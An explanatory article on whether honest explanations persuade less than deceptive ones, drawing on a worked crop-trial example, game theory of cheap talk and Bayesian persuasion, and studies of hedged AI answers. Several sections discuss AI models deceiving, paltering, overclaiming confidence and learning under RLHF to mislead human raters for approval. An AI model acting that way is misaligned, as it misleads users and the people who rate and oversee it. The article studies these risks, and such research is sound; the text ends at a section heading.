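# Why honest explanations may persuade less than deceptive ones

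## What does it mean for an honest explanation to persuade less?

An explanation is a set of reasons that a person or an AI model gives for a conclusion, and it may change a listener's mind. An honest explainer can give only reasons it believes, and must also share its doubts and any evidence that doesn't fit its conclusion, while an unconstrained explainer can give whatever reasons will work, true or false. This difference matters to AI developers because they train models partly on whether people approve of the models' answers. If honest explanations win less approval than deceptive ones, that training could push models away from honesty.

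The word "explanation" has two meanings in AI research. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that in explainable AI it traditionally means an account of how a system arrived at its output. In ordinary speech it more often means a justification, a case for why some claim is true. The two can differ completely. A model might describe its own reasoning accurately and still be wrong about the world, or give excellent reasons for a claim that it reached by some other route. Here, "explanation" means a justification, regardless of how the explainer reached the claim.

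### A farmer and ten trials

Suppose a farmer asks an AI assistant whether a new crop treatment is better than the old one. The assistant has results from ten independent trials, each of which had a 0.6 probability of favouring the better treatment and a 0.4 probability of favouring the worse one. Six trials favoured the new treatment and four favoured the old. Before the trials, neither the assistant nor the farmer had any reason to prefer either treatment, so the prior odds are even.

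The probability of this exact run of results is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ if the new treatment is better and 0.4⁶ × 0.6⁴ if the old one is. Each trial favoring the old treatment cancels one favoring the new, so the ratio of these probabilities depends only on the new treatment's lead of two trials and equals (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25. The odds are therefore 2.25 to 1 that the new treatment is better, a probability of about 69%.

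Switching is expensive, so the farmer will approve the new treatment only above 80%, or odds better than 4 to 1. Seven trials against three would have given odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%. The honest case is one trial short of that, so the farmer does not approve the treatment.

Persuasiveness is how far an explanation moves the listener's belief toward the explainer's conclusion. A farmer who trusts an honest report of the trials moves from 50% to 69%, a change of 19 percentage points. Approval is a judgment that the answer is right or good, and here the farmer withholds it. Danry and colleagues measured persuasion by having people rate statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True") before and after reading an AI explanation, and taking the change. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*,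 measured approval by asking people how confident they were that a model's output was correct, and counting anything above 50%. The farmer's 69% would count as approval by that cut-off. Whether an honest assistant loses approval therefore depends partly on how confident the listener must be before approving.

More persuasion also isn't always better for the listener. The evidence supports 69% confidence that the new treatment is better, so an explanation that raises the farmer's confidence to 84% has made the farmer overconfident, even if the treatment later turns out to be better.

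### Honesty asks for more than avoiding lies

An explainer is honest when what it says matches what it believes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from truthfulness, which requires that what a speaker says match the facts. The assistant that reports 69% is honest even if the old treatment is better, as it will be about three times in ten on evidence like this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction between dishonesty, which is stating what the system assesses to be false, and incompetence, which is stating a falsehood that it assesses to be true. It adds that researchers often cannot tell what a model assesses to be true, if anything, in which case they cannot test its honesty.

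Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for AI, partly for this reason and partly because a system that must say only what it believes has an incentive to believe falsehoods if it is rewarded for stating them. Honesty is more useful for questions about persuasion, though, because it describes the limits on an explainer who is not certain what is true.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that honesty requires more than saying only what one believes. They retell the story of St Athanasius, whose persecutors rowed past him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied "Not far away" and rowed on. He believed what he said, but he misled them by leaving out information they needed.

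A second case from the same paper concerns stakes. Norma has read the weather report and reasonably believes that it will not rain. Bob asks her about the weather because he is planning a hike that rain would make dangerous. Norma knows that some of her beliefs turn out wrong, and that Bob would not want to stake his safety on this one. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that she should not tell him flatly that it will stay dry. She should hedge with a word or phrase that marks doubt, such as "probably". If Bob were only deciding whether to take an umbrella, the flat statement would be fine.

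Both cases support a fairly strict definition. An honest explanation states only what the explainer believes, with the confidence the explainer has, and leaves out nothing that would change the listener's conclusion. The assistant thinks the new treatment is probably better, but "the new treatment is better" doesn't meet this definition, because a farmer with an 80% threshold would act on that statement but not on the assistant's actual confidence of 69%. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues treat honesty as a matter of degree, so that Athanasius is less dishonest than a liar would have been. That seems right as a moral judgment, but comparing honest with unconstrained explainers requires a fixed cutoff, and a looser one would classify a good deal of deception as honest.

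### Lying, paltering and overclaiming

An explainer can fail this test in at least three ways, each of which leaves different evidence. One is lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The assistant lies if it reports that seven of the ten trials favoured the new treatment.

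Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. In a standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. The assistant would be paltering if it told the farmer only that six separate trials found in favour of the new treatment. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering, which actively uses true statements to create a false impression, from lying by omission, which is passively failing to mention a relevant fact.

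Overclaiming is stating something with more confidence than you have grounds for. "The trials clearly show that the new treatment is better" is an overclaim if the new treatment leads by only two. People can overclaim without believing the opposite of what they say, or without having any belief about it. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when it is dangerous. By the traditional definition, Michael did not lie, because he did not believe his statement was false, but some philosophers would still say that he deceived her.

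In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a test that distinguishes lying from overclaiming in AI models. A user asks a shopping assistant about a product feature, and the assistant has a record that may show the product has the feature, show that it lacks it, or leave the entry blank. If the assistant promises the feature when the record shows the product lacks it, it contradicts its own information, whereas if the entry is blank, it is overclaiming. Liang and colleagues count both as deception but report them separately.

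Liang and colleagues also propose a measure of indifference to truth. For many statements, they estimate the probability *p* that a model internally assigns to the statement being true, and record whether the model claims that it is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). Their index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. A sincere model has *r* near +1 and a systematic liar has *r* near −1, so both score near 0, because the liar's beliefs still determine its claims, but in reverse. A model that asserts things regardless of what it believes has *r* near 0 and scores near 1. The index can miss paltering entirely, since a palterer believes each statement, and they track it separately by having another language model label the answers.

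Most philosophers' definitions of deception require an intention, and it is unclear whether AI models have intentions. Evans and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an AI lie as a false statement that some process has selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. Deception in general can be defined similarly. An explanation is deceptive if the explainer intends it to produce a belief that the explainer has reason to think is false or overconfident, or if training has selected it because it produces such beliefs.

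### How approval becomes a training signal

The main process of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to answer questions, where before it could only continue a text.
2. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives any answer a single number as its score.
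3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The usual formula for the second step, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the answers' scores. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats people's choices as noisy observations of a hidden measure of quality. The noise matters less than any consistent bias. If raters regularly prefer confident answers, the reward model will learn to give those answers higher scores.

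Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is correctness, which careful experts with no time limit might establish at great expense. The second is the rating an ordinary person gives in a few minutes. The third is the reward model's score, a cheaper approximation of that rating and the only one of the three that the language model is directly trained to raise. Lambert likewise calls the reward at best a proxy for the real objective. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including rewards for answers that a program can check, but a program can rarely check whether an explanation represents the evidence fairly.

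The farmer could also be a rater, choosing between two explanations from the assistant. In one, the assistant reports six trials against four and a 69% chance. In the other, it says the trials clearly favour the new treatment. If the farmer prefers the second, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and the assistant learns to write more of them, though nobody has asked it to deceive. A listener whose verdict is used as a score or reward is a judge, and other AI models can be judges too.

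### Three comparisons

"Deception persuades more" can be a claim about any of three comparisons, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

The freedom comparison keeps the conclusion fixed and changes what the explainer may say. The assistant argues for the new treatment twice, once honestly and once with permission to say anything. This is the most direct test of how much honesty reduces persuasiveness.

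The truth comparison is between arguments for a true conclusion and arguments for a false one. Any extra persuasiveness on the true side is the truth advantage. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), on methods for supervising AI systems stronger than their judges, measures this advantage as the reward an AI agent earns by arguing for the true answer, relative to what it earns by arguing for the false one. The judge hears each case in a separate conversation, so its probabilities for the two answers need not add up to 100%. It could be 80% sure of the true answer after hearing the case for it, and 70% sure of the false answer after hearing the case for that one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) makes the same comparison to examine whether true claims keep an advantage even when the AI may lie and invent evidence.

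In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, deceptive explanations moved beliefs more than honest ones. This result bears mainly on the truth comparison rather than the freedom comparison, because the explanations differed in their conclusions as well as their honesty. The honest explanations argued that true headlines were true and false ones false, while the deceptive explanations argued the reverse.

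In the training comparison, developers reward one model for approval and another for correctness. Wen and colleagues ran this comparison and found that the model trained for correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. Training can change which conclusions a model reaches as well as how it argues for them, so a difference in approval between the two models may have little to do with honesty.

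The three comparisons can give different answers about the same farmer. Suppose the new treatment really is better. An honest assistant leaves the farmer 69% sure of this, while an unconstrained one claims a seventh favourable trial and leaves the farmer 84% sure, so deception wins the freedom comparison. Now suppose the unconstrained assistant argues for the old treatment and invents results to support it. The farmer has heard of some of the real trials, catches a few of the inventions, and ends up only 60% sure that the old treatment is better. The true conclusion wins the truth comparison by 84% to 60%, even though the argument for it contained a lie. Finally, suppose one assistant is rewarded for the farmer's approval and another for naming the better treatment. Both might recommend the new treatment and invent the seventh trial, since a reward that checks only the conclusion is the same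 with or without the invented trial. The training comparison would then show no difference on this question.

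## Does freedom to deceive always help the explainer?

An unconstrained explainer can say everything that an honest one can, and more besides, so it seems that it could never persuade less. Let *H* be the set of honest explanations for a conclusion and *A* the set of all explanations for it, and let *b*(*e*) be the listener's belief in the conclusion after hearing explanation *e*. Every member of *H* is also a member of *A*, so

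max *b*(*e*) over *A* ≥ max *b*(*e*) over *H*.

In the crop example, the honest assistant can report only six favourable trials out of ten, which leaves the farmer 69% confident that the new treatment is better. An unconstrained assistant can claim ten out of ten. If the farmer believes this, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a confidence of about 98%.

The inequality always holds, but freedom to deceive helps real explainers only under some assumptions. One is that the explainer can find the best lie. A larger set of possible reports has a maximum at least as high, but an explainer that searches it badly may settle on a claim that the farmer knows to be false, and do worse than with the honest report. Training a model on approval is one way to search, so this assumption probably becomes safer as training goes on. Another assumption is that lying takes no extra effort and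 brings no penalties or loss of trust.

The most important assumption is that the listener's response, *b*(*e*) in the formula, depends only on what the explainer says, not on who is speaking or what else they were free to say. But a farmer who knows that the assistant may lie has no reason to treat "ten out of ten" the same way as if the assistant were unable to lie.

### A farmer who expects lies

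Suppose half of all assistants are honest and the other half claim ten out of ten whatever the trials showed. The farmer knows this and hears "ten out of ten", but can't tell which kind of assistant is speaking.

Bayes' rule requires the probability of hearing this claim in each of the two possible cases. An honest assistant makes it only if all ten trials favoured the new treatment, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰ (about 0.006) if the new treatment is better and 0.4¹⁰ (about 0.0001) if the old one is. A dishonest assistant makes it every time. The farmer therefore hears the claim with these probabilities:

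- If the new treatment is better: ½ × 0.006 + ½ × 1 ≈ 0.5030
- If the old treatment is better: ½ × 0.0001 + ½ × 1 ≈ 0.5001

The ratio is about 1.006 to 1, so the farmer's belief barely moves from 50%. But "six out of ten" can only come from an honest assistant, so it still raises that belief to 69%. Ten favourable trials out of ten are so rare that "ten out of ten" becomes less persuasive than "six out of ten" once about one assistant in 200 lies in this way.

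Liars who always make the same extreme claim are easy to discount, though. Suppose instead that the dishonest half make whichever claims work best, and that the farmer knows this. If "seven out of ten" were more convincing than "eight out of ten", more liars would say seven, and the farmer would trust it less. Liars therefore end up spread across the claims from six to ten, with each claim equally convincing. Honest assistants report six or more with probability 0.633 if the new treatment is better and 0.166 if the old one is, while liars always do. After any of these claims, the odds that the new treatment is better are therefore (0.633 + 1)/(0.166 + 1), or 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 58%.

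| Claim | Farmer believes every claim | Farmer knows that half always claim ten | Farmer knows that half make the claims that work best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six out of ten | 69% | 69% | 58% |
| Seven out of ten | 84% | 84% | 58% |
| Ten out of ten | 98% | 50% | 58% |

The honest assistant with six favourable trials has now lost 11 percentage points because other assistants lie. The liars still gain, since 58% is better than 50%, but only because the farmer may mistake them for honest assistants. If the farmer approves only above 80%, a much smaller share of liars does serious damage. Once more than about 5% of assistants lie in this adaptive way, the farmer won't approve any claim, even from an honest assistant that saw ten favourable trials.

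With no honest assistants left, the claims would carry no information. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves a general version of this. If an explainer wants only to raise the listener's belief, can say anything without penalty, and faces a rational listener who understands the situation, no message persuades. If a message did persuade, every explainer would send it whatever the facts were, so the listener would learn nothing from it.

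Little also notes that a rational listener's belief, averaged over all the messages that might arrive, must equal the listener's starting belief. This is true even when every assistant reports its ten trials honestly. The farmer's belief that the new treatment is better then averages about 65% when it is better and 35% when it is worse, and the average of the two is the original 50%. Honest reports move belief toward the truth, but nobody can move a rational listener in the same direction on average regardless of the truth.

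Manipulation can badly mislead some listeners without changing the average belief. In *Memory Manipulation*, Leung (2026) shows this with a model in which a persuader makes favourable memories easier to recall and unfavourable ones harder, and the listener knows this and corrects for it. The manipulation backfires with people who have few memories, because someone who can recall nothing favourable, even with help, infers that there was little to recall. But people with many memories can become almost certain of a false conclusion, because they recall a lot of favourable evidence and don't know how much else they have forgotten.

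### Cheap talk

Few explainers are as single-minded as those in Little's theorem. A seller may want a customer to buy slightly too much but not to go bankrupt. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes such partly shared interests when the explainer can use only cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that can be made without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot check. The explainer reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and under the paper's assumptions communication becomes more informative as interests get closer. Identical interests allow full honesty and directly opposed interests allow no communication, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare.

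Suppose the new treatment pays off on some share of the farmer's land, with every share from 0% to 100% equally likely beforehand. The assistant knows the share. The farmer wants to treat exactly that share, but the assistant's maker sells the treatment, so the assistant wants the farmer to treat 12 percentage points more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the share the farmer treats and the share that side wants treated.

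If the farmer took exact figures at face value, the assistant would add 12 points to each one. A farmer who expected this would subtract 12 points, which would give the assistant a reason to add more, so exact figures can't remain credible. The most the assistant can credibly tell the farmer is whether the share is above or below 26%. The farmer then treats a share of the land equal to the midpoint of the range, which is 13% after "below" and 63% after "above". When the true share is exactly 26%, the assistant would like the farmer to treat 38%, which is 25 points from both responses. It prefers 13% for any lower share and 63% for any higher share, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

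The assistant would do better if it could not lie and the farmer knew it. The farmer would then treat exactly the right share of the land, and the assistant's loss would be 0.12², or 0.0144. When the assistant can lie, its average loss is about 0.050, more than three times as large. The farmer treats half the land on average either way, so the assistant gains no extra sales overall from being able to lie, and the farmer's decisions are much less accurate. If the assistant's preferred share were at least 25 percentage points above the farmer's, it could not communicate at all.

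*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in the explainer's role in this game. The models generally stated the true value plus their own bias, rather than giving vague ranges. When the bias was 1 point, 99.5% of their reports fell within 0.2 points of that sum. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the models to maximise their own payoff.

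The models gained nothing by exaggerating, because the listener in this experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to their messages, which subtracted the exaggeration and recovered the truth. This result depends on the listener having the data to make that correction. A farmer who took the figures at face value would have done exactly what the seller wanted. The models that reason before answering could often state the theoretically correct ranges if told how many there should be, but being told this left models worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

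### When lying has a price

Explainers often have reasons not to lie. An auditor may catch them, false records take work to produce, and many people dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a penalty for lying to the cheap-talk model, and the penalty rises with the size of the lie. When the penalty is moderate, nearly every explainer still exaggerates in the outcomes Kartik studies, and the listener knows this and adjusts.

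Exaggeration persists in the model because telling the truth would mislead the farmer. Suppose the farmer expects every assistant to add one favourable trial to its count. If an assistant with six favourable trials says "seven", the farmer subtracts one and reaches the correct belief of 69%. If it honestly says "six", the farmer assumes it has five and stays at 50%. The exaggeration deceives nobody, yet an honest assistant persuades less than its evidence warrants. Because there are only ten trials, an assistant with ten favourable ones can't exaggerate. It says "ten", as does an assistant with nine, so the farmer can't tell them apart.

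Kartik's model approaches plain truth-telling as the penalty for lying grows very large, and becomes cheap talk as the penalty shrinks to nothing. Guo and Shmaya (2021) show in *Costly miscalibration* that an explainer can benefit from a higher penalty. In their model, a platform recommends products using probability forecasts and suffers a penalty, such as damage to its reputation, when its forecasts don't match how often the events happen. When the penalty is low, customers follow the recommendations only some of the time, because the platform could easily be overclaiming. A higher penalty makes the recommendations more credible, and the platform's best achievable result improves or stays the same.

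Guo and Shmaya's example of a real forecast that failed this test comes from the property website Redfin, which defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of getting an accepted offer within two weeks of its listing. They tracked 2,150 hot homes in one Illinois county and found that 53.1% got an accepted offer in that time. A buyer looking at a single home could not have noticed the discrepancy.

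Scoring rules can impose a similar penalty on AI models that overstate their confidence. However, *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that a model will still overstate its confidence when the approval it gains is worth more than the penalty.

### Committing to honesty in advance

An explainer might also bind itself to honest reporting before it knows the facts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant. The court knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who can say anything will call every defendant guilty, so the court learns nothing and acquits them all. A prosecutor who commits to an investigation that always reveals the truth wins convictions in 30% of cases.

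The prosecutor can do better still by choosing a less thorough investigation and reporting its result honestly. Suppose the investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Since 30% of defendants are guilty and 70% are innocent, the court sees "guilty" in 60% of cases, and the defendant is guilty in half of those, which is just enough to convict. The court knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and is still right to act on the result. Compared with complete freedom to lie, a visible commitment to honest reporting raises the conviction rate from zero to 60%, though half of the people convicted are innocent.

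In the farmer's case, freedom to deceive helps the assistant only if the farmer doesn't know about it. To approve the new treatment, the farmer needs at least seven of the ten trials to favour it, which has about a 22% chance of happening. An assistant that the farmer knows to be honest therefore wins approval about 22% of the time, while one that the farmer knows will say anything never does. If the farmer wrongly believes that this second assistant is honest, it wins approval every time.

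So honesty makes the assistant more persuasive here if the farmer knows about it, and less persuasive if not. A farmer who knows that the assistant has to be honest responds differently to each claim, which makes "seven out of ten" worth saying. Otherwise, the farmer responds to each claim the same way whichever assistant makes it. The honest assistant then just has fewer claims to choose from, so the original subset argument applies in full. For example, if the farmer knows that half of assistants make the claims that work best, an honest assistant with only four favourable trials leaves the farmer at 31%, while a liar with the same evidence would leave the farmer at 58%.

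But visible honesty doesn't always help. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, note that requiring an explainer's messages to be true can help or hurt it, depending on what the two sides want. If 70% of defendants were guilty, the court would convict by default, so a prosecutor the court had no reason to believe would still win every case. A prosecutor who had to reveal the truth would win only 70%. Commitment has no value to the prosecutor in a case like that. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) calculates the share of all possible preferences of the two sides for which commitment has no value. The share is at least a quarter when the listener has two actions to choose from, and at least 1 in 27 when there are three. These are shares of mathematical possibilities, so they don't measure how often commitment would help in practice.

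Partial commitment can help surprisingly little. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, consider a government that wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The bank issues the report as planned with a known probability; otherwise, the government secretly chooses its contents. Without any report, the firm invests 1 unit. The government can raise average investment to 1.5 units if the bank is always independent and to 1.33 if it is independent two-thirds of the time, but cannot raise it at all if the bank is independent less often than that. Fudenberg and Pei (2026) find that an explainer who publicly commits to one experiment, but can secretly run others and disclose the results selectively, may lose the full benefit of commitment if the listener is unsure how many others it could run.

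People respond to commitment roughly as the theory predicts. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested this with 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The listener earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the explainer earned $2 whenever the listener guessed red. Explainers announced a reporting plan before the draw. In some sessions they could secretly revise it after seeing the ball, and the listener knew the probability that the original plan would apply.

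Listeners responded more to the announced plan when it was more likely to bind the explainer. When explainers were free to misreport, more commitment made communication more informative. In sessions where the plan applied 80% of the time, the announced plans were moderately informative (0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the secret revisions were almost uninformative (0.02). Some explainers behaved as though they had no commitment power even when they did, so they missed out on credibility they could have had.

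### Where deception should win

The theory predicts that unconstrained explainers will out-persuade honest ones when the listener can't verify the claims, doesn't discount them enough, and won't check them later. The evidence on whether listeners discount enough is mixed. Fréchette and colleagues cite several earlier cheap-talk experiments in which listeners were too trusting. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites similar findings, but also an experiment in which listeners gave messages too little weight. It adds that human explainers tend to reveal more of the truth than theory predicts, which would make some trust reasonable. Overly suspicious listeners will penalise honest and dishonest explainers alike, unless they have some way to tell the two apart.

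The other two conditions depend on the situation. If the farmer can ask for the trial records, the assistant can only choose among true results. Its selection can still mislead, but it can't include the invented seventh trial. If the farmer will see the harvest, he or she can stop trusting an assistant whose confident recommendations keep failing, so an assistant that expects to be consulted again next year has a reason to protect that trust.

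People who rate AI answers for training may spend only a few minutes on an explanation. They often have no records to check it against and never learn whether its conclusion was right, so they have little basis for deciding how suspicious to be. The reward model that takes their place is even closer to the fixed listener of the subset argument. If developers hold it constant while the language model trains against it, it gives the claim "ten out of ten" the same score however often the language model has made that claim falsely, until the developers retrain it on new ratings.

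## What does admitting uncertainty cost an explanation?

An honest explainer has to say how sure it is, and the listener may find it less persuasive as a result. In the crop example, the assistant is 69% sure that the new treatment is better. Suppose it says "I'm not sure, but the new treatment may be better", and the farmer ends up only 60% confident. A rival assistant with the same evidence claims to be 90% sure, and the farmer believes it and becomes 90% confident. The difference is 30 percentage points. Of these, 9 arise because the farmer took the hedge to mean less confidence than the evidence supports, and the other 21 because the honest assistant could not claim to be more than 69% sure.

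The 9 points are lost because of wording, and a better phrase might recover them, but no rewording can recover the 21 points, which come from a limit on how much confidence a calibrated assistant can state. An explainer is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 69 of every 100 claims it makes with 69% confidence are true. Here a calibrated assistant can state at most 69% confidence, and the farmer approves the new treatment only above 80%.

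### The ceiling

The ceiling also applies on average. A calibrated explainer's average stated confidence equals the share of its claims that are true. Suppose the assistant always recommends the treatment that won more of its ten trials, and tosses a coin after a tie. It will be right about 73% of the time, so its stated confidence has to average about 73%. It can say 98% after ten wins out of ten but only 50% after a tie. An assistant that claims 90% every time overstates its accuracy by about 17 points.

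To pass the farmer's threshold honestly, the assistant has to collect more evidence. If another ten trials also split six to four, the new treatment would lead by four trials in total, and the assistant could honestly claim 84%. Until then, it loses the farmer's approval to anyone who claims 90%. Eight favourable trials out of ten would support roughly that figure.

This much is arithmetic. What the wording costs is an empirical question, and the experiments disagree.

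### Doubt from human advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, showed people the forecasts of two imaginary financial advisers, who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One adviser was well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to assume that this adviser knew more. When listeners can't check what a speaker knows, they treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This works when speakers are calibrated, because those who are more confident on average are also right more often, but it fails when some speakers overclaim.

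Gaertig and Simmons (2018) argue in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* that this preference is narrower than it looks. They asked people to forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. People rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, people more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. On this evidence, the crop assistant should avoid "I'm not sure" and say confidently that, based on the trials, the chance is 69%.

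*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) gives further evidence that expressing uncertainty in numbers helps preserve trust. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom (1,484,000). One group saw only this figure, a second also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The verbal statement lowered average trust in the figure from 4.52 to 3.51, about three quarters of a standard deviation. The range lowered it only to 4.31, a change that was not statistically significant. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell a little after the verbal statement and not at all after the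 range.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the verbal statement, because only the range showed how large the error might be. To address this, van der Bles and colleagues varied the amount of doubt in a second experiment, halving or doubling the range and replacing "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot". These changes did not significantly affect how uncertain people thought the figure was, though people trusted it a little more when the doubt was small. The verbal statements still reduced trust more than the ranges did. People seem to have responded mainly to whether the text expressed doubt, and in what form. That is discouraging for a calibrated explainer, which needs its listener to respond differently to 69% and 84%. But people reading about unemployment had little basis for judging whether a given range was wide or narrow, whereas a farmer with an 80% threshold would know what to do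 with each number.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, made the same comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. Even this very wide range lowered trust in the figure only slightly and did not affect trust in the source. A statement of doubt without numbers could lower both. In a further study of 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, numerical ranges also had little effect on trust in projections of deaths. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment on projected COVID-19 deaths, in which people who saw a range expressed less general trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

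All these ratings measure trust in a statistic or its source, which is different from persuasion. The farmer could trust the assistant's 69% completely and still not switch treatments.

Expressing doubt may even help some speakers. In *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) gave people a restaurant review by either an expert or an amateur, who sounded either certain or uncertain. The amateur was more persuasive when certain, but the expert was more persuasive when uncertain. Karmarkar and Tormala argue that an expert's doubt surprises readers, who then pay more attention to the review, which makes it more persuasive if its arguments are strong. An explainer must already have a reputation for expertise to gain in this way. The gain would presumably shrink if experts hedged so often that it no longer surprised anyone.

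### Hedged answers from AI

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of how people react to hedges from a language model. In the study, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. One group saw no hedges. For another group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". The people who saw these hedges agreed with the AI less often (75% of the time, against 81%) and got more questions right (73%, against 64%). But they were less keen to use the system, rating their desire to use it at 2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 in the group without hedges. One participant called the system "very non-committal".

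The hedges in this experiment appeared at random, on right and wrong answers alike, so people couldn't use them to work out which answers to doubt. The hedges probably helped because people already trusted this AI far too much. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were right only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI at all. Almost anything that lowered trust would have improved those results. If the AI had been right on 95% of the questions, random hedges might have done more harm than good.

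The wording of the hedge mattered too. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker, statistically insignificant effects on agreement and accuracy, and did not reduce people's desire to use the system. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger that seems to conflict with this, since it found first-person hedges more persuasive than impersonal ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person engages people more and so strengthens any message, including a warning. Oba and Berger also found that hedges implying a high likelihood, such as "probably", persuade more than ones like "possibly".

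How much people rely on an uncertain answer can depend heavily on how the uncertainty is worded. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on AI answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% for both "It's most likely" and "I am sure it's". An assistant that is 69% sure could defend either "not sure" or "most likely" as literally true, but almost nobody would rely on an answer that began with "not sure", and people would treat "most likely" as if it expressed certainty. If "most likely" leaves the farmer more than 80% sure, the assistant has in effect overclaimed even if the phrase is literally true, which is another reason to give the number.

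In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right, going mainly by its explanation. With the models' ordinary explanations, people tended to be overconfident in the answers and could hardly tell right ones from wrong ones. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, they rated the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

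Steyvers and colleagues then had the models rewrite their explanations to express low, medium or high confidence, at three different lengths. People's confidence rose with each step from "not sure" through "somewhat sure" to "sure". It also rose with length, though longer explanations did not help people tell right from wrong. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time when the model gave only its answer and its level of confidence. So a model that hedges can win back some of the belief it loses by writing more, whether or not the extra words contain any evidence. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a small study of a related task, found something similar. Explanations raised 28 people's average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61%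 to 63%.

When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where a model's wording happened to match its internal confidence, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers were no more accurate, because few of them knew enough to correct a model they doubted.

### Putting hedges in the right places

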